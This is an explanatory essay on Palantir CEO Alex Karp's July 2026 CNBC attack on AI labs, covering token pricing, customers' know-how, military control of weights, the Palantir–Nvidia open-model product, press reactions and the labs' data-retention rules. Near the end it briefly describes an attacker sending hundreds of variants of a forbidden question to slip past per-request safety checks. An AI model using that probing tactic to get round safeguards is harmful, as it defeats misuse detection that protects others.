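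In another appearance, which CEOInterviews.AI quotes without a date in its profile *Alexander Karp*, Karp said that the labs discount tokens to get at customers' intellectual property and improve their models with it. On that theory, the lab in the example gives up $3 in exchange for the customer's know-how.

Later in the same answer, Karp redefined "true cost" as "what you make minus what you lose", where the loss is the value of your business. This sounds more like a net gain than a cost. By this measure, a manufacturer that saves $5 million a year with a lab's model but gives away know-how worth $20 million is $15 million worse off, whatever it paid for the tokens. The result depends almost entirely on the value of the know-how, which Karp didn't estimate and his customers probably couldn't.

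### The battlefield

Karp had brought up the military in his first answer, saying that everyone who uses language models on the battlefield runs them on top of Palantir's ontology. He later said that soldiers have "serious trust issues" with the frontier labs. Around the sixth minute, he asked whether the Department of War or the lab gets to control the weights when the department asks a lab for an application. He also asked whether the country was really going to "outsource the battlefield" to "the consensus view in Silicon Valley," which he called "effing insane."

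Karp, giving his own opinion, called it insane to let the AI industry's opinions govern how the country fights. Some headlines wrongly had him calling the industry itself "effing insane", including those on Moore (2026), *‘Something has gone completely wrong’*, and the Spanish-language Forbes report, Roush (2026), *El multimillonario de Palantir califica la industria de la IA*.

Karp gave no example in the clip, but the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was the obvious one. In March he had argued that a supplier should not set terms for the military. Now he offered a technical remedy, which was for the military to hold a copy of the weights so that a lab that dislikes a mission cannot switch the model off or change it.

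However, "consensus" was a strange word for the situation in July. Seven other companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon in May, so Anthropic looked more like the exception. Owning the weights also wouldn't make the military independent of private suppliers. If everyone who uses language models in combat depends on Palantir's ontology, as Karp boasted, then the armed forces already rely heavily on one company whose chief executive also has strong views.

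### "Oversold", and the wealth tax

Karp then said the people he deals with are "livid" and started quoting them: they pay for tokens that create no value, and the labs are stealing from them. Without a break, Karp continued that "these people" are also "creating a wealth tax that does not help the poor". He said it starts with the billionaires and everyone at the table would end up paying it, "only to punish us". It is hard to tell where he stops speaking for his customers and starts speaking for himself. Gilmour ends the customers' quotation just before the mention of billionaires, which seems about right. By "us" Karp surely meant himself and the television anchors, since few manufacturers would worry about a tax on billionaires.

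SiliconANGLE took the "wealth tax" to be the high prices the labs charge businesses. Some of Karp's wording doesn't fit that reading well, because nobody would expect a token price to help the poor, and it would be strange to say that such a price starts with billionaires. Novak thought Karp meant an actual tax, and connected the remark to proposals for taxing AI companies to fund jobs programs or pay citizens a dividend. Anthropic had floated that idea in case unemployment reached 25%.

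A real tax makes more sense, though probably one on rich people as well as AI companies. Karp had been predicting something similar for weeks. In June he told CNBC that full nationalization was likely, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) described the equity stakes that Sanders wanted as a tax on the labs, with returns eventually going to Americans. Two weeks after the July interview, Karp predicted that AI would make his fortune 20 times larger while middle-class workers got modest raises, as Fore (2026) reported in *With a $15 billion net worth*. He called wealth going to unrelatable "tech bros" the country's biggest problem.

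Karp's argument on 1 July seems to have been that the labs frighten the public with what their models can do, voters turn on everyone getting rich from AI, and the resulting tax punishes the rich without helping the poor. He left out most of these steps, but he did give the cause, saying the labs had "irresponsibly oversold" their models.

Karp said that the labs' sales pitch was "it's dangerous for everyone". He then spoke as an imaginary lab that can supply its model to "all your adversaries" but not to the Department of War, and can't safely give it to an American business either, because the business's alpha might pass to the model the next day. Overselling normally means promising too much, which would fit his complaint about worthless tokens. Calling a model dangerous is compatible with that, because it also implies that the model is powerful. Axios understood his point to be that the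 labs call their models dangerous without making clear how they would protect a customer's intellectual property if that were true.

This was thin evidence. Karp didn't say which lab had supplied which adversary. The part about the Department of War was at best half true, even of Anthropic, which had refused the military only two uses of Claude. The idea that talk of danger had hurt the labs had better support. Axios found developers who blamed Amodei's warnings for the government's restrictions on new models, and one who was using Anthropic's tools less, partly because of those warnings.

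### Phone a chief executive

"You sound pretty angry," Quick said. Karp replied that this was "the voice of American business that is being channeled through me". The YouTube clip ends soon afterwards, but Gilmour quotes what Karp said next. He invited everyone watching, especially investors "who think somehow this is working", to test him by calling two or three chief executives, promising not to quote them, and telling them that "Madman Karp" was on television saying they were livid. He said the executives would be "twice as livid as me".

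The offer was fair, and unusual for a man making claims about private conversations, but it has problems as a test. An investor who opens the call with Karp's complaint is inviting the executive to agree with it, and two or three calls would reveal little about a whole country's businesses. Even an executive who honestly answered "livid" would only be describing a mood. To find out whether the tokens created any value, the investor would have to ask what the company had spent on them and what it had got back.

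The conversation then moved away from AI pricing. According to Novak, Karp complained that the Democrats had "kicked out" their critic of the far left, and said that people on the far right imagine "warlocks roaming the street, building technology". He said China doesn't have that problem. He named the United States, China and Israel as the three biggest technology countries. When Sorkin pressed him about Israel's dislike of an American memorandum of understanding with Iran, he said he would keep his views on Israel for private conversations with the Israelis.

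He also praised Anthropic. Axios reports that he called Amodei a "historic figure" and said he had never seen anything like the success of Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing companies in American history. That success is hard to reconcile with the picture he gave of a country full of customers who get nothing for their money. Rapid growth doesn't prove Karp's customers wrong, because companies sometimes buy a lot of something before they find out whether it works, particularly when they are afraid of falling behind. But Karp didn't explain why the customers were still buying.

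## What Palantir was selling: open models whose weights the customer owns

On 29 June, two days before Karp's CNBC interview, Palantir and Nvidia announced a product for institutions that want a capable language model without renting one from a lab. It runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models through Palantir's software on computers the customer controls, which can be air-gapped (cut off from any unsecured network). The customer can train the models on its own data and owns the result, including the weights, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

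Nvidia aimed the announcement mainly at American government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It promised "custom frontier-quality models" but didn't name any agency that had bought one or give a price or test score.

Palantir supplies a bundle of Foundry, the Ontology, AIP and Apollo, which the companies call the Sovereign AI Operating System. They had published a design for it in March, according to *The Revocable License*, an essay by Harmonious Discourse that is critical of Palantir. Harmonious Discourse observed that Palantir charges for everything in the arrangement except the model. Nvidia can afford to give Nemotron away because customers need chips to run it.

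Nemotron is more open than most open-weight models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. He placed Nemotron between the two because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data. An agency can modify the model freely but cannot check everything that went into it.

### How the model is supposed to improve

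A model that a customer installs and leaves alone stays as it was on the day its developer finished training it. Palantir and Nvidia want theirs to get better with use. Nvidia calls the process a "data flywheel", and Karp told investors in November that fine-tuned open-weight models "ignite a self-improvement loop", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). For the manufacturer with the late truck, it could work like this:

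1. The manufacturer installs Nemotron and Palantir's software on its own machines. It may first train the model on records it already has, such as past delays and what planners did about them.
2. Staff use the model, and the software records what happens. One record might hold the details of a delay, the orders the model looked up and its proposal to send replacements from the nearest warehouse. It would also hold the planner's correction, which was to use a different warehouse because the nearest one was saving its stock for a bigger customer.
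3. Engineers turn the records into training examples. Each example pairs a situation with the response the planner approved.
4. The engineers post-train the model on these examples, which means they continue its training so that it fits this particular work. The training adjusts the weights to make the approved responses more probable.
5. They test the new version on cases it has not seen and, if it does better, put it to work. The manufacturer keeps the new weights, and its staff start producing the next batch of records.

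In the most common form of step 4, the penalty for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the approved response. If the model gives the planner's choice a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises that probability to 60%, the penalty falls to 0.5. After enough similar corrections, the model tends to follow the rule about the bigger customer, even if nobody has written it down.

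All of this can happen on an isolated network, but a model trained there learns from only one institution. A planner who reviews 50 proposals a day produces about 12,500 records a year. That is probably plenty for training a model on routine decisions, but a rare emergency might appear only twice. The records also include the planners' mistakes, which the model will tend to repeat. Training on narrow work can also make a model worse at other tasks, so the customer needs engineers who can test for that.

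Post-training also weakens the ontology's access controls, one of its selling points. AIP can stop a planner from looking up another region's orders, but it can't attach permissions to individual facts inside the weights. If engineers train one model on every region's records, it may reveal one region's business to a planner in another. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to leave the sensitive records out or train a separate model for each group of staff.

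### The nine-point post

On 30 June Palantir posted nine "thoughts on the importance of AI sovereignty" on X, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*. AI sovereignty is an institution's control over the data, models, weights and computers its AI depends on. Palantir warned that institutions giving up this sovereignty hand control of their future choices to others, "who are likely to exploit it for their gain and your loss", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy*.

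Palantir told institutions to hold on to their data. As the consultancy Artefact paraphrased it, an institution that hands over its data gives away both its present advantage and the raw material for the next one. Palantir then made a similar argument about weights: "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate." It reasoned that fine-tuned weights are an institution's distilled memory, so whoever gets the weights gets the alpha. Palantir wrote that with the right architecture, institutions can "own their tribal knowledge, and compound it as alpha."

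The argument about weights is right only for a company that has had a model trained on its own records. Without further training, a Nemotron model's weights contain nothing from the customer. If a lab trains a closed model on the company's records and keeps the trained model on its own machines, the company can't take it elsewhere.

Fine-tuned weights also become outdated quickly. Lambert's timeline of important open models lists new releases from Chinese labs in June, July and August 2026. A customer that moves to a better model generally can't transfer its fine-tuning, because the changes made to one model's weights don't fit another's. It has to train the new model on the old records. Palantir's advice about data therefore seems sounder than its advice about weights, since a company that still has its records can redo the training.

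Palantir also attacked tokenmaxxing, the practice of using as many tokens as possible and treating high usage as a sign of productivity. It described this as "the addictive feeling of false progress" and said the practice rewards throwaway scripts over solid software. It also said that companies selling tokens have a reason to "refuse to charge based on value". Karp illustrated this point with his billion-dollar example on CNBC the next day.

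In the last four points, which are about whom to trust, Palantir told institutions not to let politics choose their technology, to value real expertise, to learn from organizations that deliver under pressure, and to trust track records. Two weeks earlier, France's prime minister had announced that the country's domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier, and Palantir may well have had that kind of decision in mind. The advice to trust track records also favors Palantir, which has been selling to governments for two decades.

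In early July, Palantir followed the post with a white paper, *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which sets out 15 steps for institutions.

Artefact agreed with much of the diagnosis but thought the full remedy was oversold. It argued that most organizations can get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost by renting frontier models through software that lets them switch between models. It would keep self-hosted models for sensitive work and insist on owning weights only where training had put a company's own know-how into them.

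### How far behind open models are

Owning a model makes little sense if competitors can rent a much better one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

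Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, had found a slightly longer delay in September. According to its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models in a general index of ability were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader.

Index points are hard to translate into work, so Mozilla also compared the length of tasks models can do. It used data from METR, a research group that times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. By this measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind. The horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so it was about 1.74 times as long as that of open models. When closed models have a horizon of 12 hours, open models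 have one of about 7 hours.

Mozilla concluded that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is generous, because a model that fails half the time is useful only if someone checks its work. Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models is doubling faster than that of closed models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is far from certain. Mozilla noted that the gap reopens with every round of releases.

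These figures make Nemotron look better than it was. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in early December, so an unmodified Nemotron must have been more than 93 days behind on the same measure. American agencies are also unlikely to put Kimi on a classified network because it is Chinese. For them, Ergo is probably the better guide to what an American open model can do, and it was almost six months behind.

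### Matching the frontier on one task

Karp said on CNBC that Palantir could bring an open model up to the level of a frontier one. He probably meant on a particular customer's task, since Nvidia's models are behind frontier models overall. Nvidia similarly wrote that strong open models "can deliver frontier capabilities" with "domain-optimized harnesses", which are the instructions, tools and checks that engineers build around a model for one field. Nvidia reported no experiment to support this.

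There is better evidence for the weaker claim that open models are already good enough for many jobs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese lab Zhipu) capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, it said, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. This assessment covers the models before any customer trains them further.

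Cursor built its coding model on one of Moonshot's, which is closer to what Karp proposes. But Cursor is a software company with its own AI engineers and many records of programmers at work. A hospital or a manufacturer would have fewer of both, which is partly why it might hire Palantir.

A fair test of Karp's claim has to separate the model from Palantir's software, because the software helps closed models too. A planner who uses Claude through AIP gives it the same order details and tools that Nemotron would get, so comparing Nemotron inside AIP with Claude in an ordinary chat window would mostly measure AIP. A fair test would run both models inside AIP on, say, 1,000 past delays that neither had seen. If Claude picked the planner's solution 90% of the time, and Nemotron picked it 80% of the time before post-training and 91% after, Karp would be right about that task. A customer with good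 records could run this test before signing a contract.

He might well be right fairly often. Many business decisions leave limited room for improvement, so if two models both choose the right warehouse nearly every time, the more capable one has little advantage. Post-training also adds company-specific knowledge that no frontier model has, although a company can put some of this in Claude's prompt instead. The claim is much less plausible for long or unfamiliar problems, where old records help less and general ability matters more.

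### Depending on Palantir instead

The customer owns the weights but only licenses the software that makes them useful. theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, by Amit Eyal Govrin, called this a weakness in a product it otherwise praised highly. Govrin, who runs a consultancy on sovereign AI, would ask any vendor whether a customer could copy the software that coordinates the model, data and tools, and run it without the vendor's help. Govrin thought customers could increasingly do this with the model, but not with Palantir's software. The product also ties the customer to Nvidia's chips.

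Stardog, which sells competing data software, made the same objection in *Data Sovereignty* (2026). It argued that a company can own all its data and still depend on a proprietary platform for its ontology, permissions, workflows and application logic. Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, told investors that enterprises want to own "the operational definition of the data, logic, actions, and security of their enterprise", according to CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In*. Palantir's customers build that definition as an ontology inside Palantir's software, which makes Stardog's objection hard to dismiss.

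Palantir answers that customers can switch models and take their data with them. Being able to switch models protects a customer that has trouble with a lab, but not one that has trouble with Palantir itself. Portable data helps more, but a manufacturer that left Palantir would still have to rebuild the actions, permissions and connections to its warehouses on another system.

Post-training could make leaving harder still. A model trained on records of planners working in AIP learns how to call AIP's tools. The manufacturer could take those weights to another platform, but some of the training it had paid for would be useless there.

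European governments had raised this worry before Palantir published its post. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace Palantir's software with software from the French company ChapsVision. The DGSI had started using Palantir in the years after the 2015 Paris attacks. According to Harmonious Discourse, Lecornu said France could not depend on partners who had just shown that they could cut off access to Anthropic's models. Four days earlier, the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of those models. Palantir replied that its contract remained fully in force.

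The product Palantir announced two weeks later would have met part of Lecornu's objection, because nobody in Washington could switch off a Nemotron model on French machines. Palantir's software would probably keep running there too, but an export order might stop the company from updating or repairing it, and an intelligence service could not tolerate that for long. As Govrin pointed out, Palantir offers American sovereignty, which a German ministry may not want. Germany's military has kept Palantir at arm's length, according to The Next Web.

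In Britain, the argument is about whether a customer could stop using Palantir's platform. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, awarded a Palantir-led group a contract worth up to £330 million in 2023 to build a data platform. Palantir is not allowed to sell the data or train AI on it. But International Policy Digest's *Palantir and the State’s Nervous System* argued that if the NHS could not leave the platform "without severe institutional disruption", public control had already begun to erode. The British government began reviewing the contract in 2026.

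France may provide the first real measure of how hard it is to leave Palantir. The DGSI's move to ChapsVision is due to run until 2028, whereas the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The comparison is a little unfair to Palantir, because the DGSI renewed its contract for three years in December 2025 and may not want to pay for two systems at once.

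## How the press, allies and the labs responded in July

Most early reports of the interview focused on Karp's behavior. On the morning it aired, Gilmour described a CNBC anchor "left stunned" as Karp "blows his stack". Novak called the interview "wildly unhinged" and listed Karp's flailing arms, his unfinished sentences, including one about Sweden, and his squirming at the end. Novak also recalled a conference appearance in late 2025, when many people thought Karp looked as if he had taken cocaine. The news site Semafor had attributed his behavior there to a sugary Mexican Coca-Cola. Aaron Rupar, a journalist known for posting television clips on X, shared the interview and called it a "televised nervous breakdown".

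These reports did include the substance of Karp's argument. Gilmour quoted him at length, including the charge about data, the demand to control the weights and the invitation to phone a chief executive. But neither Gilmour nor Novak tried to find out whether Karp was right. A columnist at TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, thought the people laughing at Karp were judging "fluency and affect" and ignoring the content, much as people do with text written by AI. The Stack called the interview "fairly sober" but "extremely self-serving", and said that running open models on your own computers was hardly a new idea.

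The next day Axios focused on a customer revolt rather than Karp's manner. Besides Coinbase and Cursor, it cited Microsoft, which was considering a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and the fast-growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Axios concluded that the American labs no longer looked untouchable, but expected them to recover because the lead in AI changes so often.

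Axios' examples support Karp on price but undercut his claim that tokens create no value, because a company that switches to a cheaper model still wants what the model produces. If tokens created no value, companies would be giving them up, and Axios named none that had. None of its examples involved stolen know-how.

The Wall Street Journal ran the most sympathetic headline in the mainstream press, *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (Higgins, 2026), on a column published around 11 July. Higgins thought the argument was really about whether the companies that use AI or the labs that develop it capture the value it creates. But the only chief executives he quoted besides Karp were Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both sell AI, and the column included no complaints from hospitals or manufacturers.

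The one customer mentioned, Starbucks, was a counterexample. That week, a media report that Starbucks was using AI to replace software from Microsoft and IBM had briefly shaken both companies' shares. If the report was right, Starbucks was getting a good deal from AI, and the established software companies were the ones with reason to be livid.

### The share price on the day

Palantir's shares closed up 7.7%, at $125.62, on the day of the interview, according to StockStory's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a rise of about 9%, which was roughly the afternoon figure. It also reported that other AI companies' shares dipped. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet listed their shares, so that dip is weak evidence that investors believed Karp.

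StockStory explained the rise without mentioning the interview. It attributed the rise mainly to the Nvidia partnership and to a financial disclosure showing that President Trump owned at least $1 million of Palantir shares and had recently bought more. Palantir had also announced an Army contract for Foundry and a larger deal with the aviation company Surf Air Mobility. An analyst at the investment bank Guggenheim had upgraded two other software companies, Salesforce and ServiceNow, arguing that fear of AI had pushed their share prices too low. That argument could have lifted Palantir's shares too, regardless of Karp's interview.

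The Nvidia partnership is a weaker explanation than it looks, because the companies had announced it two days earlier. The interview may have helped the shares by bringing the partnership to more investors' attention. Still, with so much news on one day, nobody can say how much of the 7.7% was due to Karp. Large moves were also not unusual for Palantir, whose shares had moved by more than 5% on 28 days in the previous year, about one trading day in nine.

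The gain lasted at least until 10 July, when the shares closed at $126.79, according to the Star-Telegram. They were still down more than a quarter for the year. The Star-Telegram thought investors already accepted that companies want control of their data, and were worried about paying roughly 91 times Palantir's expected earnings.

### Supporters with a stake in Palantir

Karp's most prominent supporter was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 2 July Sacks wrote on X that when "legacy media types" called the interview a "crash-out", it was a clue that Karp was saying something insightful. (By that standard, every bad interview would be insightful.)

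Sacks also had a better argument, which was about competition and didn't depend on theft. According to Higgins, Sacks listed Anthropic's products for programming, security, law and science, and said each had entered a field served by companies that built on Anthropic's models. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's method was to "watch where value is being created, then move in directly."

Sacks called Karp "exactly right" on the next day's episode of *All-In*, the technology podcast he co-hosts, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Palantir's Alex Karp Was 'Exactly Right' to Warn Enterprises*. He cited the design company Figma as a victim and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed a duopoly, and that Anthropic's push for stricter safety rules could strengthen it. He argued that AI safety for a business really means control over its own computers, models, data and alpha. Schaaf noted in *Safety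 Switch* that this neatly turned "safety", Anthropic's favorite word, against the company. Schaaf compared the labs to Amazon, which can watch a product sell well in its store and then make its own version.

Sacks had long criticized Anthropic, and he had a financial connection to Palantir. *David Sacks*, published by his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, lists Palantir among his early investments. A waiver let him keep his Palantir holding while he worked for the White House, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* (2025). He had sold some technology holdings, including Amazon and Meta, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told the broadcaster that he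 had received "sham ethics waivers". He may have sold his Palantir shares by July 2026, but when Axios and Benzinga reported his support, neither addressed whether he still held them.

Two of his co-hosts had also invested in Palantir early, according to Kahn. Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that Anthropic had worked with drug companies before announcing its own drug development program. Jason Calacanis alleged that Anthropic had used data from Cursor to build its competing coding tool. Calacanis also said he had been "shouting about this for over a year", The Stack reported. He thought the labs were giving startups free tokens, and large companies discounted ones, in order to steal their ideas. He recommended using only open-source software, which, taken literally, would rule out Palantir's platform too.

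Three of the podcast's four hosts had invested in Palantir at some point. They could still be right, and Sacks' list of products is easy to check. But their agreement with Karp does little to independently confirm what he said about his customers.

Support from people with no commercial stake is harder to find. Battelle received several emails that began "He's not wrong", and some added that Karp had a point "even if he is kind of toxic". These came from only a handful of readers of one blog, but they suggest that people who disliked Karp recognized the complaint.

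### Kahn's verdict

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, published a full critique of the interview on 7 July. He wrote that Karp "kind of" had a point, "but only if you squint." He judged much of what Karp had said to be self-serving, inaccurate or contradictory, and some of it to be all three.

The three criticisms mostly apply to different parts of the interview. One is that Karp's advice on pricing was self-serving, because he wanted the labs to charge for results, as Palantir does. Kahn thought the accusation of theft was inaccurate, because the labs' policies prohibit training on business customers' data without permission. The third is that Karp contradicted himself when he described businesses as "chillaxing" about AI, since many were worried about what they were getting for their money. This last objection is a little unfair, because if Quartz was right that Karp meant resignation,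 a chief executive could be both worried and resigned.

Kahn also conceded that many large companies were disappointed with their returns and anxious about the cost of tokens, though others reported real benefits. He accepted that a few companies, including Palantir, had reason to fear the labs, particularly companies that work closely with a lab on new products. He also thought the labs had taken valuable material without permission, but from publishers, musicians and artists, whom Karp probably did not have in mind.

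The critique makes most sense as an argument about which businesses are at risk. Boeing has little to fear from Anthropic, which isn't going to build airliners, but a lab might well sell a product like a software company's own. On this view, Karp presented a danger to Palantir and a few similar companies as a danger to every business in the country. Kahn ended with a friend's theory that Karp and Nadella were really worried about the labs' coming share listings, which could lead investors to sell older technology shares. Even if correct, this guess about their motives wouldn't make either man's claims false.

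I would put more weight on his account of who is at risk than on his verdict about theft.

 

Kahn's conclusion about theft relies mainly on the labs' promises, and an outsider would have trouble detecting a breach. He also mainly considered whether labs would compete directly with companies like Boeing, whereas Karp had talked about alpha passing to a third party. A lab could hurt Boeing without building aircraft if its tools gave Boeing's competitors the same know-how.

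### Nadella and Zuckerberg

Nadella had been making a calmer version of Karp's argument since June, and Higgins remarked that nobody accused Nadella of having a meltdown. At Stanford in July, Nadella said he wasn't sure how a company that is "just a consumer of a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude) could keep its value, let alone create more.

In mid-July, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella published a post arguing that businesses pay for AI twice, once in money for tokens and again in the knowledge they hand over to make the model useful (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises*). He said models learn from the "exhaust" of people's work, meaning their prompts, the tools their agents use and above all their corrections. The planner's correction about the nearest warehouse would be an example.

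Nadella's account is more precise than anything Karp said about alpha on CNBC. Nadella also names the same records that Palantir and Nvidia want customers to collect and train on. The dispute is over whether the labs train on them too. Fortune's headline described Nadella as warning that labs were "quietly mining customer data to build competing products". In the article, Nolan described a milder warning that businesses were giving the labs the ability to compete with them one day.

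Nadella also complained of a double standard, since the labs train freely on the open internet but restrict businesses from learning from the labs' models in the same way. He advised companies to keep their own data, build private "learning environments" in the cloud and use software that lets them switch between models. Nolan implied that Microsoft sells exactly what Nadella was recommending.

Zuckerberg complained only about price. Meta had just announced a new version of its AI model with a paid tier, and he told Bloomberg that some other labs' pricing was "very extreme", with "very high margins". He thought Meta could offer similar intelligence for much less.

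Karp also thinks the labs charge too much, but he had said on CNBC that they lose money because customers refuse to pay the true cost. Zuckerberg's claim that margins are high seems to contradict that. Both men could be right if a lab earns a good margin on its tokens but spends more than that training its next model. For example, if it sells $10 billion of tokens that cost $4 billion to supply and spends $9 billion on training, it has a 60% margin on tokens and still loses $3 billion. If Zuckerberg is right about the margins, ordinary price competition could solve part of the customers' problem without an ontology.

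Nolan found some evidence that businesses were already moving to open models. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, said open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through its AI gateway, which connects customers' software to various models. Open models' share of spending is probably smaller because they tend to be cheaper. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan he saw companies shifting to open models to control costs and better understand what they were building on.

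Vogels' remark has some credibility because Amazon has invested in Anthropic and had a reason to say the opposite. But Amazon's interests are mixed. Higgins reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had quietly raised concerns about Anthropic's new models before the government restricted their export in June.

### The labs' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic said almost nothing in response to Karp. They had not responded when Bratton reported Karp's similar attack in June. On 9 July, Battelle had not seen a formal response but was sure one was coming. About two days later, Higgins wrote that neither company had directly answered Karp.

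An unnamed insider at one of the labs told Higgins, "We would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics," and said Karp "does well talking his own book", a traders' phrase for praising an investment you already hold. The description was fair, and Karp had admitted on air that he was profiting, but the insider didn't address any of the questions Karp wanted customers to ask.

The labs had sensible reasons to keep quiet. A public reply would have kept the story going, and Palantir brings them business by offering their models to its own customers. The labs could also point to existing policies on training. They would have found it harder to answer Karp's question about whether they planned to enter their customers' businesses, which Anthropic had already done in programming and design.

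In August, NDTV's *AI Firms Like Anthropic Are Trying to "Drug Addict" Us* reported that both labs had said over the previous month that customers' data was secure and not used for training. OpenAI had also said that businesses must opt in before it uses their data to improve its models. These assurances didn't address competition. NDTV didn't name a spokesperson or quote a statement, so it is unclear whether the labs were answering Karp or repeating their standard policy.

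Karp had also asked whether the provider keeps the data, and by October the two labs were competing over "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Forlini reported that companies increasingly wanted guaranteed control of their data and that more of them were looking to open models to get it.

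## Do the labs take their customers' data?

The labs do receive their customers' data. Every prompt goes to whoever runs the model, who usually keeps a copy for about 30 days unless the customer has arranged otherwise. Karp alleged that the labs also use what is valuable in those prompts for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise in their business contracts not to train models on customers' text without permission, and nobody has produced evidence that either has broken that promise. But the promise has exceptions, and customers can check only a small part of it.

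### A prompt's path through a lab

If the manufacturer sends the planner's prompts about the late truck directly to a lab, the order details travel encrypted, so someone tapping the line couldn't read them. The text is decrypted before it reaches the model. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe. OpenAI's contract lets it share confidential information only with contractors who need it and have accepted equally strict duties. If the model uses an outside tool, the tool owner's rules apply to any data sent to that tool.

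The lab's machines then process the text in readable form. None of the privacy arrangements described below changes this, so the customer has to trust whoever runs the machines at least until the answer is finished.

The machines often cache part of the prompt, keeping the intermediate numbers that the model calculated from it so that the next request with the same opening costs less. Anthropic's caches last five minutes or an hour, according to its *Prompt caching*. Its *API and data retention* says the caches are held in memory and deleted promptly when they expire. OpenAI may keep an encrypted cache on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. A cache of this kind only saves the customer money and can't replicate the customer's business, despite Karp's remark about caching on CNBC.

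The lab also keeps a log in case someone is misusing the model. OpenAI stores prompts and responses in its abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic describes its default inconsistently. Its documentation for the coding tool Claude Code lists 30 days as the standard for all business users, including those who pay by usage. Elsewhere Anthropic tells programmers that it does not keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models. A customer who cares about the difference should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing how long it keeps their data.

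Some features keep text for longer than the 30 days that logs of individual requests last. OpenAI keeps the files a customer uploads until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. It also keeps the stored conversations of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic does the same with the transcripts of its hosted agents. A company that lets a lab run its agents may therefore leave months of its planners' work on the lab's machines.

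OpenAI promises to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the customer leaves, except when it has a legal duty to keep the content or the content broke the rules. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require it to destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, although copies may remain in automatic backups.

### Who can read the logs

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read stored conversations with its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that if automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and that Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years.

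Customers who want less of this can ask for zero data retention, which both labs grant only to customers they approve. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises these customers that OpenAI staff cannot review their content, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law.

"Zero" is a slight exaggeration. Caching continues, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks but not the text it checked, except that it can keep text its systems flag. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement from a customer for particular models, with written notice. It may then store the customer's text, encrypted and closed to human readers unless the law requires otherwise. If it is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the text its systems flag and let people read it.

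Anthropic made a much bigger exception on 9 June 2026, three weeks before Karp's interview. It began requiring that data from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this rule overrides any earlier promise to keep less. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, and a system that checks each request separately and then deletes it would miss the pattern.

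That explanation is reasonable and has nothing to do with training. But a bank that had negotiated zero retention now had to choose between that protection and Anthropic's best model, so Karp's question about where a provider keeps the data was more timely than most of the people mocking him realized.

OpenAI saw an opportunity and, on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If the system finds misuse, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the problem but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule.

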